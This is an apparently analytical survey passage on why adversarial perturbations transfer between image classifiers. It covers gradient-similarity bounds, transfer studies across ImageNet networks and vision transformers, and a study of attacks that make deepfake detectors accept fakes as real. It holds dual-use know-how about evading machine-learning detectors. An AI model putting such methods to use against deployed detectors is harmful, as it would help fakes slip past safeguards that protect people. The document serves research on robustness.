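1. They trained a linear and a quadratic model on the 3s and 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and gradient perturbations with an l2 length of 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time.
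2. They then allowed negative pixel values and altered two pixels near the centre of each picture. In a 3, one of the two was positive and the other negative. In a 7, both had the same sign. This is an XOR pattern: the class depends on whether two signs differ, not on either sign alone.
3. The linear model can only add up weighted pixel values. Neither centre pixel separates the classes by itself, so this model ignores the pattern and continues to rely on the shape of the digit.
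4. The quadratic model can multiply the two pixels. The product is negative for every 3 and positive for every 7, so it predicts the label perfectly.
5. Ordinary gradient perturbations, which alter the shape of the digit, still mislead the linear model. Reversing the sign of one centre pixel reverses the product and misleads the quadratic model. Neither perturbation works on the other model, and an attacker who wants to mislead both has to combine the two.

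The example also shows how the class-average argument can fail. If each centre pixel is positive equally often in both classes, its average is the same for 3s and 7s. Shifting a picture along the difference between the class averages then changes neither pixel, so the product that the quadratic model relies on stays the same.

The two models meet most of the working test for distinct responses. Both are accurate, each fails under small perturbations of its own, and transfer fails in both directions. Gradient masking probably doesn't explain the failure, because a linear model's gradient points along the same line at every picture. A stronger attack on the linear surrogate would follow that line too and still miss the centre pixels. However, Tramèr and colleagues didn't report transfer rates for the altered data or compare the attacks with random noise, so it is unclear whether the failure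 was complete. They also didn't try several surrogates. A second quadratic model would probably learn the same product and reveal the weakness, so the difference is between two *classes* of model, which is the kind of difference Lord and colleagues asked about.

The example is artificial because the experimenters added a feature that perfectly predicted the label but that one of the models could not represent. Most modern networks can represent both the shape of a digit and the product of two pixels, so their designs would not make one network use only the shape and another only the product. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any natural dataset has a similar effect.

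### How gradient similarity limits transfer

The XOR models differ in which pixels their scores respond to, and the angle between their input gradients captures this difference. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived how much of an attack's effect survives a given angle. Let g_s be the surrogate's input gradient and g_v the victim's. An attacker with an l2 limit of ε moves the picture by δ = ε·g_s/‖g_s‖. If the victim's loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by

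g_v · δ = ε‖g_v‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the gradients. A white-box attack of the same size would raise it by ε‖g_v‖. The transferred perturbation therefore keeps a share cos θ of the white-box effect, and cos θ is the gradient similarity.

To first order, the perturbation succeeds if cos θ is at least α, the same threshold as in the lemma. This means it has to be 1/cos θ times as long as a white-box perturbation, or about 14 times as long at a cosine of 0.07, the rough estimate from the GFCS query counts. If the gradients are exactly perpendicular, the perturbation fails at any length.

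With an l∞ limit, each pixel value moves by the same amount, so only the signs of the surrogate's gradient matter. The share that survives is the fraction of the victim's total absolute gradient on pixels where the two gradients have the same sign, minus the fraction on pixels where their signs differ. In the toy classifier from the first section, this share was 60%.

The formula depends on the length of the victim's gradient but not the surrogate's, which cancels out. A victim with a large gradient can therefore fail under perturbations from a poorly aligned surrogate, while a robust victim may fail only if the surrogate's gradient is closely aligned with its own. This is one reason gradient similarity alone does not predict the transfer rate.

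Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on models that distinguish 8s from 9s, training surrogates and victims on separate sets of 5,900 images. The models included support vector machines, logistic regression and small neural networks. Across surrogate-victim pairs, gradient similarity correlated with the ratio of the victim's error under transferred perturbations to its error under white-box ones. Most of these models are linear or only mildly curved, so a first-order formula should work better on them than on deep image networks, which are much more curved.

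### Why perpendicular gradients are not enough

The gradient at the original picture is a good guide only if the victim's gradient stays roughly the same as the picture moves. Mathematicians call a model β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. The victim's loss then rises by at most

ε‖g_v‖ cos θ + βε²/2.

When the gradients are perpendicular, the first term is zero but the second remains. Suppose the victim's loss has to rise by 1 to change the label and the attacker can move the picture by 0.5. The second term is then β/8, so a perturbation along a perpendicular surrogate gradient cannot succeed if β is below 8. With a larger β, the victim's loss may curve upwards sharply enough for the perturbation to succeed.

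Yang and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, illustrate the extreme case with two jagged decision boundaries that lie almost on top of each other while their gradients are perpendicular nearly everywhere. They proved upper and lower bounds on the probability that a perturbation misleads both models, and used these to design a training method for groups of networks. For a targeted attack, the upper bound is

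P(transfer) ≤ (ξ_s + ξ_v) / (L − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²).

Here ξ_s and ξ_v are the average losses of the surrogate and the victim on clean data. L is the lowest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's chosen class on any clean picture, B is a limit on the length of both models' gradients, and S is the highest gradient similarity at any picture and label. The bound applies only if the denominator is positive.

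To succeed on a model, the perturbation must bring the loss for the chosen class below the loss for the correct class. It can lower one, raise the other, or do both, and each change is at most εB plus a curvature term βε²/2. The denominator also contains √((1 + S)/2), the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. No perturbation can be within less than half that angle of both gradients, so its effect on at least one model is correspondingly weaker. The rest of the required difference has to come from a high initial loss for the correct class, which is rare in accurate models.

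The bound depends only weakly on gradient similarity because it uses the half angle. A perturbation halfway between two perpendicular gradients has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it keeps 71% of the full first-order effect on both models. In a made-up example where each average loss is 0.05, L is 6, εB is 2 and βε² is 0.5, the bound is 4.8% for perpendicular gradients and 6.7% for parallel ones. If βε² rises to 2.5, the bound for perpendicular gradients exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

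The parallel case includes two copies of the same model, so a bound of 6.7% there means that the attack rarely works even on the surrogate. The theorem therefore guarantees weak transfer mainly between models that are robust anyway, whereas two models must both be fragile to respond distinctly. The theorem can tell these two situations apart only within a narrow range, where the attack is strong enough to mislead each model but too weak to mislead both at once.

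The lower bound for a targeted attack is

P(transfer) ≥ (1 − q) − (η_s + η_v) − [ε(1 + q) + c_s(1 − q)]/(c_v + ε) − [ε(1 − q)/(c_v + ε)] · √(2 − 2S′).

Here q is an upper bound on the probability that the attack fails on the surrogate, η_s and η_v are the models' error rates, and S′ is the *lowest* gradient similarity at any picture and label. The terms c_s and c_v compare the change in each model's loss, corrected for curvature, with the length of its gradient. The bound rises as the gradients become more similar. Yang and colleagues conclude that the link between similarity and transfer is tighter for smooth models.

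The lower bound helps identify which properties favour transfer, but it is a very weak guarantee and cannot be used to predict how much transfer to expect. Every perturbation transfers perfectly between two copies of the same model, yet the bound for them is zero or less whenever c_v + ε is positive. In this case, S′ is 1 and the last term disappears. Also, c_s is at least as large as c_v, because c_s is the maximum of a quantity over pictures with curvature added, and c_v is the minimum of the same quantity with curvature subtracted.

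Both bounds also require a finite β. Many image networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The gradients of these networks jump wherever a unit switches on or off, so no finite β exists and the theorems don't strictly apply to them.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, replaced β with the curvature of the loss at the data points. This is easier to measure but can miss curvature further along the perturbation's path. They trained surrogates on adversarial examples with increasingly large perturbation limits. The surrogates became steadily smoother, but their gradients became less similar to the victims'. Transfer improved at first and then declined, which they attribute to the trade-off between the two properties.

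Smoothness thus limits the harm to a victim from a perturbation perpendicular to its gradient, but it also keeps a surrogate's gradient informative over a longer distance, which gives the attacker a better perturbation. Demontis and colleagues had seen this second effect in 2018, when models trained with stronger penalties on large weights were better surrogates on average, even with a fifth of the training data.

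### Different representations, same responses

All these results concern a model's response to its input, not its activations. Gupta and colleagues prove that input perturbations transfer perfectly between networks with equal outputs but different activations. The second half of their proof covers perturbations that an experimenter adds to the activations instead.

As before, the first network has output w · φ(x), and the second has activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw. This time Q is a random rotation or reflection, and H is the number of activations. The most effective change to the first network's activations, within an l2 limit of ε, is δ = εw/‖w‖, which changes the output by ε‖w‖. Adding the same δ to the second network's activations changes its output by w · (Qδ). The ratio of the second effect to the first is

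R = w · (Qw)/‖w‖²,

the cosine of the angle between w and its rotated copy.

A random rotation sends w in a random direction, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1 in H dimensions. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the expected ratio is 0. The squares of the H coordinates sum to 1, so each averages 1/H, which is the variance of R. With 512 activations, as in the final layer of the image network ResNet-18, the absolute value of the ratio is typically about 0.04 and has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding 0.2. A perturbation of the activations is therefore almost useless on the second network, even though the two networks share every adversarial example.

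Gupta and colleagues looked for the same contrast in ten ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random seeds and were trained on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy. They used one, three, five or seven of the networks as surrogates to compute a single perturbation from 20 images of one class, intended to make a network predict another chosen class. They added it either to the images or to the activations at one of four layers. Image perturbations worked about as well on the remaining networks as on the surrogates, or slightly less well. Activation perturbations worked on the surrogates but much less often on the other networks. They transferred best at the earliest layer tested, and allowing larger perturbations or using more surrogates did not help.

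The activation perturbations failed, which fits the proof, although separately trained networks differ by more than a rotation. The image perturbations succeeded, but this is weaker evidence that the networks share fragile features. The smallest l∞ limit was 0.25, about eight times the common limit of 0.031 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A change that large could add a rough pattern of the chosen class to the picture, and any accurate classifier might respond to it. Networks with identical designs and training data are also the most likely to respond alike.

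Two networks can therefore represent inputs differently and still respond to them in the same way. Gupta and colleagues use the distinction between representations and responses to explain why some attacks fail to transfer between vision-language models, but an attacker who can only submit ordinary pictures to an image classifier cannot directly change its activations.

Some internal differences do change how a network responds to inputs. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied small networks with more classes to represent than hidden units. Such a network cannot give every class its own perpendicular direction, so evidence for one class also affects the scores of others. This overlap is called superposition. In their synthetic task, each class has its own group of input values, and the correct label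 is the class whose group has the largest sum. They could therefore check that a perturbation had changed the network's answer without changing the correct label.

The simplest of these networks multiplies the input by a matrix W_e to get the hidden activations, then scores each class c by taking their dot product with a vector w_c. The best perturbation for raising class k's score above class j's is proportional to W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j). Perturbations from an ordinary gradient attack had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. Transfer between networks rose from 5% to 98% as their arrangements of class directions became more alike.

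This result is compatible with the proof about rotations. Rotating all the hidden activations and class vectors together leaves W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j) unchanged, but changing the angles between class directions changes it. With six classes and two hidden units, for instance, the class directions are arranged around a circle. There are 60 possible orders, not counting rotations and reflections, and each makes different classes interfere with one another. Two networks with different orders can both be accurate but respond to different perturbations.

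The networks at the 5% end come closer to distinct responses than the XOR models in one respect, because training produced the difference and both networks have the same design. But in this task the classes must share very little space, and Stevinson and colleagues found that correlations in the data shape how the classes are arranged. Networks trained on similar data tend to arrange their classes similarly, which favours transfer between them.

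## Transfer measured across many trained image networks

Stevinson and colleagues found pairs of trained networks with almost no transfer between them, but the networks were tiny and the task was artificial. Other research groups have tested full-size image networks by computing perturbations on each one and trying them on all the others. Transfer rates vary widely between pairs. The cause is harder to identify, because networks with different designs usually also differ in training, input size and fragility.

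### A similarity score based on transfer

In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) compared 69 ImageNet networks. They chose networks with accuracies between 79% and 83%, so that accuracy differences would have little effect on the results, and left out any trained on extra data. They computed perturbations for 5,000 pictures on each network, using 50 gradient steps and an l-infinity limit of 8/255.

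They summarised each pair in a score called similarity by attack transferability, or SAT:

SAT(A, B) = ln max(ε, 100 · (t_AB + t_BA)/2)

Here t_AB is the transfer rate from network A to network B, and t_BA is the rate in the other direction. Both are measured only on pictures that A and B classify correctly. The small constant ε keeps the logarithm defined when nothing transfers. If 20% of perturbations transfer one way and 10% the other, the mean is 15% and the score is ln 15, or 2.71. If every perturbation transfers, as between two copies of the same fragile network, the score is ln 100, or 4.61.

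Raising e to the power of a score turns it back into a percentage. Doing this to an average of scores gives the geometric mean of the percentages, which is never higher than their ordinary average, so the percentages below may be slightly lower than the typical transfer rate.

| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S, a small vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
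| Settings such as the learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training regime | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

The average score among the 69 networks was 2.73, or about 15%. Hwang and colleagues concluded that architecture makes networks more diverse than training does. But the 69 networks also had different seeds and settings, and some had different training regimes, so their low average does not come from architecture alone. For ResNet-50, changing the training regime but not the architecture reduced the transfer rate from 69% to 26%. However, these regimes were unusually varied. Some networks learned without labels, and two of the ResNet-50s had also trained on up to a billion unlabelled images. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the remaining drop to 15% is due to architecture.

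Hwang and colleagues described each network by 13 design choices. They fitted a model that predicted a pair's SAT score from the choices on which the two networks differed, then shuffled one choice at a time to see how much the predictions changed. The basic type of network, such as convolutional or transformer, mattered most. The design of the first layer and the input resolution mattered about as much as the activation function or the use of attention. The effect of resolution may come partly from the test, because the researchers resized the perturbed picture when two networks took pictures of different sizes, and resizing can weaken the perturbation.

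When Hwang and colleagues sorted the networks into ten groups by SAT score, some groups contained both convolutional networks and transformers. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, was in the same group as the transformer Swin-T. Both start by cutting the picture into patches of 4 by 4 pixels. A vision transformer with patches of 32 by 32 pixels was in a group made up mostly of convolutional networks.

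The ranking of pairs hardly depends on the attack. On eight of the networks, scores from AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, correlated at 0.98 with the original scores, and attacks designed to transfer well gave similar results. But 15% is not an upper limit, because a better attack could double every pair's transfer rate without changing the ranking.

A low SAT score also doesn't show that two networks respond differently. The score averages the two directions, so a mean of 15% could come from 30% one way and almost 0% the other. It doesn't subtract the errors that random noise of the same size would cause.

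When transfer between two networks is low, their mistakes on ordinary pictures tend to overlap slightly less. Hwang and colleagues averaged the outputs of the two networks in each of the 2,346 pairs and measured how much this reduced the error rate. The reduction tended to be larger for pairs with lower SAT scores, but the correlation was only −0.32. The mean reduction was 7.13% for two networks from the same group and 7.84% for two from different groups.

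### How much depends on the random seed

Even with the same design, data and settings, about a third of perturbations failed to transfer between networks trained from different seeds. The share can be much larger with other attacks. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) trained 101 VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. They used one as the surrogate and the rest as victims. On average, a perturbation misled 36% of the victims, and 23% of them made the same wrong prediction as the surrogate. With small convolutional networks on MNIST, the averages were 8% and 2%.

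They then computed matching perturbations on two surrogates that also differed only in their starting weights. In 80% of cases, the two perturbations either both succeeded or both failed. This agreement fell to 27% after the researchers dropped the perturbations that had misled no victim. The surrogates agreed in all the dropped cases, so dropping them could only lower the figure, and it probably makes the starting weights look more important than they are.

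The difference in attacks explains much of the gap between these results and the 69% that Hwang and colleagues found. Katzir and Elovici used a method that follows the surrogate's decision boundary and produces perturbations that barely cross it. If the victim's boundary is slightly further away, they fail. Hwang and colleagues kept raising the surrogate's loss for all 50 steps, which usually takes the picture well past the boundary. Changing the seed therefore probably shifts the boundaries a little and leaves the two networks with mostly the same weaknesses.

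The choice of picture mattered more than the choice of perturbation. On MNIST, the share of victim networks that a perturbation misled had a standard deviation of 0.18 across all perturbations but only 0.02 among perturbations of the same picture. Some pictures seem to lie close to a decision boundary in nearly every network.

Another of their experiments shows that a transfer rate can be a misleading measure of similarity. They tried the MNIST perturbations on 100 random forests, which classify a picture by a vote among many decision trees. The perturbations misled 74% of the forests on average, compared with 8% of the neural networks. A convolutional network clearly does not share more features with a random forest than with a copy of itself trained from another seed, so the forests were probably just easier to mislead.

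Katzir and Elovici concluded that transfer is of little use to an attacker who can't tolerate a single failure. That conclusion is reasonable for perturbations that only just cross a boundary, but their experiments don't rule out more reliable transfer from stronger ones.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Vision transformers are the ordinary networks most likely to respond differently from convolutional ones. Convolutional networks combine information from distant parts of an image only gradually, while transformers use an operation called attention to exchange information between all patches from the first layer on. The two types also differ when their activations are compared.

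Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, measured transfer among three families of networks: vision transformers (ViT), ordinary ResNets, and Big Transfer models (BiT). BiT models are convolutional like the ResNets, but they were first trained on a larger collection of photographs, as the transformers were. For each pair of networks, the researchers took 1,000 pictures that both classified correctly, tried three attacks and kept the highest transfer rate. The table gives their results on ImageNet with an l-infinity limit of 0.062, about twice the usual limit.

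| Surrogate | Victim: ViT-B-16 | Victim: ViT-L-16 | Victim: BiT-50x1 | Victim: ResNet-50 | Victim: ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | – | 89.1% | 40.8% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| ViT-L-16 | 90.9% | – | 40.0% | 43.7% | 40.8% |
| BiT-50x1 | 9.8% | 8.4% | – | 24.7% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 18.8% | 55.3% | – | 86.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.9% | 22.1% | 54.1% | 89.4% | – |

Perturbations transferred about 90% of the time within the ViT and ResNet families. Between the families, 40% to 44% transferred from the transformers to the ResNets, and 19% to 26% in the other direction. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 0.031, only 13.0% transferred from ViT-L-16 to ResNet-56, and 5.3% in the other direction. The strongest white-box attacks still reduced the accuracy of every one of these networks to 0%. The CIFAR-10 pair therefore seems closer to having distinct responses than most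 ordinary networks are.

But transfer was also low between some convolutional networks. Only a quarter of the perturbations from BiT-50x1 worked on ResNet-50, and perturbations transferred between two BiT models of different sizes on 25% and 28% of ImageNet pictures in the two directions. On CIFAR-10, perturbations transferred to BiT-50x1 more often from a transformer, ViT-B-32 (61%), than from ResNet-56 (23%). Architecture can't explain this difference. Pretraining (the training a network receives before it learns its final task) might, because the ViT and BiT models had both learned from the larger collection. But the order was reversed on ImageNet, so pretraining can't fully explain the results.

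A mismatch in input size can also remove much of the transfer between networks that are otherwise nearly identical. Mahmood and colleagues tested two versions of ViT-L-16, one for pictures 224 pixels wide and one for pictures 512 pixels wide. Transfer was 64.5% from the smaller size to the larger and 43.4% the other way, while two different ViT designs with the same input size reached about 90%.

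### The frequency explanation

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, found the same lopsided transfer with a single-step attack. An image's low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, and its high frequencies carry fine detail. As a possible reason for the lopsided transfer, they argued that convolutional networks rely more on high frequencies than transformers do.

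They tested the first part of this argument by computing perturbations on a network, keeping only the high or only the low frequencies, and applying the result to the same network. With perturbations limited to 0.01, the high frequencies alone reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 77.6% to 3.3% and that of ViT-B/16 from 75.7% to 33.4%. The low frequencies alone reduced accuracy only to 59.0% and 55.8%, respectively. When the transformer received features from a ResNet instead of raw patches, it became almost as sensitive to fine detail as the ResNet-50, and the high frequencies reduced its accuracy to 7.3%.

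If this account is right, perturbations from a convolutional network consist largely of fine patterns that hardly affect a transformer. Perturbations from a transformer must consist more of coarse patterns, which affect both types. But Shao and colleagues only assumed this last step, since they never tested filtered perturbations from one network on another.

One check by Hwang and colleagues is evidence against frequency as the main cause. On their eight networks, which included both types, an attack restricted to low frequencies gave about the same SAT scores as the ordinary attack. If fine detail were the main cause of the gap, removing it should have made the two types look more alike.

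The transformer's greater robustness may explain part of the gap. Under AutoAttack with a tiny perturbation limit of 0.001, ViT-B/16's accuracy was 39.8% and the ResNet-50's was 13.2%. This difference alone would make transfer from convolutional networks to transformers weaker than transfer in the other direction, even if the two types relied on the same patterns.

### How much of the gap comes from weak attacks

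Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, showed that ordinary attacks make poor use of a transformer surrogate. A vision transformer splits a picture into patches and processes them in a series of blocks, along with a list of numbers called the class token, which collects the information needed for the prediction. An ordinary attack uses only the prediction made from the class token after the last block. Naseer and colleagues applied the network's final classifier to the class token after every block and attacked all the resulting predictions together.

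The tokens from the early blocks were almost useless for this purpose because the final classifier had not been trained on them. So the researchers added a small module after each block and trained only these modules, for one pass through the ImageNet training images. The table shows transfer from the transformer DeiT-B to ResNet-152 with a limit of 16/255, before and after these changes.

| Attack | Last block only | All blocks, with added modules |
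|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradient steps | 25.56% | 49.10% |
| The same with momentum, which carries over part of each step to the next | 44.66% | 70.18% |
| Momentum and random changes to the picture at each step | 59.14% | 84.92% |

All six tests used the same two networks, so the rise from 26% to 85% comes entirely from changing the attack. The limit was twice the one Hwang and colleagues used, which probably raised all the rates. Even so, most of the apparent resistance of convolutional networks to perturbations from transformers seems to come from weak attacks.

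The method does not help attacks in the other direction, where transfer was weakest. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the ordinary form of the last of the three attacks succeeded on 62% of pictures against the convolutional network ResNet-152 but only 17% against the large transformer ViT-L. It succeeded on 59% against T2T-7, a transformer that merges neighbouring patches in stages. The success rates against the two transformers differed far more than those against T2T-7 and ResNet-152. If a gap remains after stronger attacks, it is between convolutional surrogates and particular transformers, not transformers in general.

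Mahmood and colleagues also showed that one perturbation can often mislead both types at once. They added the gradients of a BiT model and a ViT, after weighting the ViT's gradient by the ViT's attention to each part of the picture. They attacked a system that chose one of the two networks at random for each picture, and succeeded 91.8% of the time on ImageNet. An average that high means the perturbations misled both networks on at least about 84% of pictures. The attack requires full access to both networks, and its success doesn't prove that they share features, because a single perturbation can combine two separate changes, each aimed at one model, as in the XOR example.

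Newer attacks offer even more ways to improve a weak result. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) sorts more than a hundred transfer attacks into six groups, including methods that transform the image, modify the surrogate model or combine several surrogates.

### A controlled comparison of 60 deepfake detectors

Surveys of published networks can't easily separate architecture from training, because each network comes with its own training recipe. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, avoided this problem by training the networks themselves in every combination of three properties:

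- six designs, or backbones: the convolutional networks ResNet34, Xception and EfficientNet-B4, and the transformers DeiT-S, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T;
- two kinds of pretraining, on ImageNet or on face recognition;
- five sets of fake pictures to learn from: swapped faces, faces with altered expressions or movements, fully synthetic faces, edited faces, or all four kinds together.

This gave 60 detectors and 3,540 ordered pairs of surrogate and victim. The attacker tried to make a detector accept a fake picture as real. Mamede and colleagues perturbed 2,000 fakes on every detector, with a limit of 8/255, using a version of AutoAttack and a second attack called CW-EOT. CW-EOT seeks a perturbation that still works after small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise, and it pushes the picture past the surrogate's decision boundary by a set margin.

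AutoAttack and CW-EOT had average success rates of 99.78% and 99.96% on the detector used to compute the perturbation (the surrogate). On other detectors, the averages were 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for CW-EOT. How far the perturbations cross the surrogate's boundary probably explains part of this difference, since those that barely cross it transfer poorly.

Mamede and colleagues isolated the effect of each property by holding the others fixed. To measure the effect of sharing a backbone, for example, they fixed the surrogate's pretraining and training data, and the victim's, then compared pairs that shared a backbone with pairs that didn't. They averaged the difference over all such choices. The table gives the average increases in transfer rate, in percentage points.

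| Property shared by surrogate and victim | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Type (convolutional or transformer), with different backbones | 3.73 | 7.12 |

All eight effects were statistically significant. Under both attacks, being of the same type had a much smaller effect than sharing pretraining. An increase of 3.73 points is still substantial when the average is 7.21%, so the divide between convolutional networks and transformers does affect transfer here, but it is far from the main influence. Transfer from transformers to convolutional detectors didn't differ significantly from transfer in the other direction, so the lopsided pattern of 2021 may depend on the particular networks and their training.

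The backbone mattered most under AutoAttack, while pretraining and training data mattered most under CW-EOT. The measured similarity between two networks therefore depends on the attack. Mamede and colleagues suggest that a shared backbone gives detectors similar boundaries close to an image, while shared data leads them to learn overlapping cues. They didn't measure gradients or activations, so this is a guess.

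Hwang and colleagues could establish only an association between design and transfer, because their networks differed in many ways at once. Mamede and colleagues set the properties themselves and so came much closer to showing that shared pretraining causes more transfer, although they trained each combination only once and can't rule out some effect of chance. Neither study shows that differences in features are the reason. Neither observed the features that training produced, and a difference in fragility or a poor surrogate gradient can produce the same transfer rates. Testing the explanation requires training that deliberately changes which features a network uses.

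The detectors were also less accurate than the ImageNet networks. On a mixture of all four kinds of fake, they ranked a random fake above a random real picture only 75.3% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained on one kind scored 93.1% on that kind, but the attacked pictures covered all four. The transfer rates count only fakes that the victim had caught, but a detector may have caught unfamiliar kinds only narrowly. Almost any perturbation would then easily make it mistake them for real pictures.

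### Why the best surrogate chosen afterwards gives an upper bound

Averaging over surrogates can make a victim look safer than it is, since most surrogates may be poor matches. Mamede and colleagues therefore also counted a picture as vulnerable if *any* eligible perturbation misled the victim. With all 59 other detectors and both attacks available, the average success rate rose to 96.37%.

They repeated this with stricter rules. A surrogate could not share the victim's backbone, and its training set could not contain all the kinds of fake the victim had learned from. The rate was then 29.71% with AutoAttack, 62.59% with CW-EOT and 64.48% with both.

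These figures are upper bounds on what an attacker could achieve by choosing one of these perturbations for each picture without feedback from the victim, because the researchers chose the best perturbation after seeing how the victim responded to all of them. Most rules for choosing in advance will do much worse. Suppose 30 surrogates each mislead the victim on 5% of pictures, independently of one another. The chance that at least one works on a given picture is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, but an attacker who picks one at random succeeds only 5% of the time.

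Under the strict rules, each victim had 30 or 40 eligible surrogates, so two attacks gave 60 or 80 perturbed versions of every picture. An attacker who could submit them all and see the victim's outputs would reach the full 64.48%, but this would be a query attack. The bound also applies only to these perturbations, and better attacks or surrogates could exceed it.

The 64.48% figure is weaker evidence of shared features than it looks, because the strict rules still allowed surrogates with the victim's pretraining, and all the detectors had learned from the same real pictures. Shared pretraining had the largest effect under CW-EOT. The result shows that a different backbone and different fakes don't protect most pictures, but it leaves open what would happen between detectors with no common training.

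### Networks with no classes in common

Transfer can occur even when the surrogate was never trained on the victim's classes. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues combined ImageNet classes in groups of five to form 30 broad classes, such as "snake" and "large vehicle". They trained surrogates on 15 of the broad classes and victims on the other 15, so the two groups shared no classes or training pictures. All the networks were convolutional.

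A targeted attack normally raises the surrogate's score for the chosen class, which is impossible if the surrogate doesn't have that class. Inkawhich and colleagues used a related class in its place:

1. They submitted ordinary pictures from the surrogate's classes to the victim and recorded the labels it returned. The victim labelled many of the lizards as snakes, for example.
2. To make the victim predict "snake", they computed a perturbation that made a picture resemble a lizard to the surrogates.
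3. They tested the result on six victims with different designs, using a limit of 16/255.

They compared two ways of computing the perturbation. One raised the surrogates' final score for the substitute class, and the other made activations in several earlier layers resemble those of the substitute class.

| Chosen class | Substitute class | Predicted as the chosen class, final score | Predicted as the chosen class, earlier layers | Any wrong class, earlier layers |
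|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (terrier or retriever) | Spaniel | 13.8% | 69.2% | 75.4% |
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Snake | Lizard | 12.3% | 56.5% | 69.8% |
| Beetle | Spider | 2.5% | 5.7% | 45.9% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1% | 2.1% | 59.9% |

The best targeted rates were as high as many untargeted rates between networks trained on the same classes, and they depended heavily on the attack.

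The last two rows show that some substitutes failed even though the victims often confused the classes on ordinary pictures. Two networks can therefore respond similarly to whole objects but differently to the small changes an attacker makes. When Inkawhich and colleagues divided the classes so that fewer related ones fell on opposite sides, the best targeted rate dropped to 44.8%, for "large vehicle" with "train" as the substitute. Tashiro and colleagues had earlier found that surrogates trained on other classes gave almost no help in targeted attacks. That fits this result, since they had not matched each chosen class with a related one.

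The untargeted rates are weaker evidence. In the first test, attacks on the final score caused errors on 24% to 32% of pictures for all eleven pairs of classes, regardless of how closely the classes were related. This narrow range suggests that many of the errors came from the size of the perturbation, and random noise within the same limit would have been a useful comparison.

In a harder test, Inkawhich and colleagues used ImageNet networks to attack networks trained on Places365, a dataset of 365 scene classes, about ten of which also occur in ImageNet. With "mountain tent" as the substitute for "campsite", the victim networks labeled 59.5% of the perturbed pictures "campsite" and gave 88.9% some wrong label. "Geyser" worked as a substitute for "hot spring" only 6.6% of the time. Networks trained on separate datasets and labels can therefore still respond similarly, since both datasets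 consist of photographs and share many objects and textures.

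## Training experiments that change which features a network uses

Researchers have tested whether shared features cause transfer by changing what a network learns and then measuring transfer again. They have changed the labels, the training objective and the amount of adversarial training, and some have also trained groups of networks to differ from one another.

### Learning from another network's perturbations

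Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that perturbations work because they contain patterns that really do predict the label. Their definitions, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, restate them, apply to two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns a picture into a number. It is useful if

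average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ, for some positive ρ,

and robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst allowed perturbation δ:

average of the lowest value of y·f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some positive γ.

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. For example, if y·f(x) averages 0.1 and an allowed perturbation can lower it by 0.5, the worst-case average is −0.4. The feature helps classify ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

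To test whether such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on perturbations alone:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, they chose a wrong class and computed a small perturbation that made the network predict it. The l2 limit was 0.5, or about 2 brightness levels per pixel value if spread evenly.
3. They relabelled the perturbed picture with the wrong class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might carry the label "cat".
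4. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures only.
5. They tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

The new network classified 63.3% of the test pictures correctly when the wrong labels were random, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, every picture of a given class received the same wrong label. A network that learned the visible shapes would get the test pictures wrong, because every dog in its training set was labeled as another class. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so much of what the network learned must have come from the perturbations.

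Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled pictures made with a ResNet-50, and separately measured how well perturbations from a ResNet-50 transferred to ordinary networks of each architecture. The architectures that learned more from the relabelled pictures were also more easily misled by the perturbations. An architecture that easily learns the patterns a ResNet-50 uses probably also learns them from ordinary photographs, so an attacker can reverse them in both networks at once.

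The relabelling experiment shows that one network *can* learn another's non-robust features. The evidence is weaker that networks do so in ordinary training and that this causes transfer. That evidence is a correlation across five architectures, which may instead arise because some architectures are better at picking up any faint pattern.

### Changing the training objective

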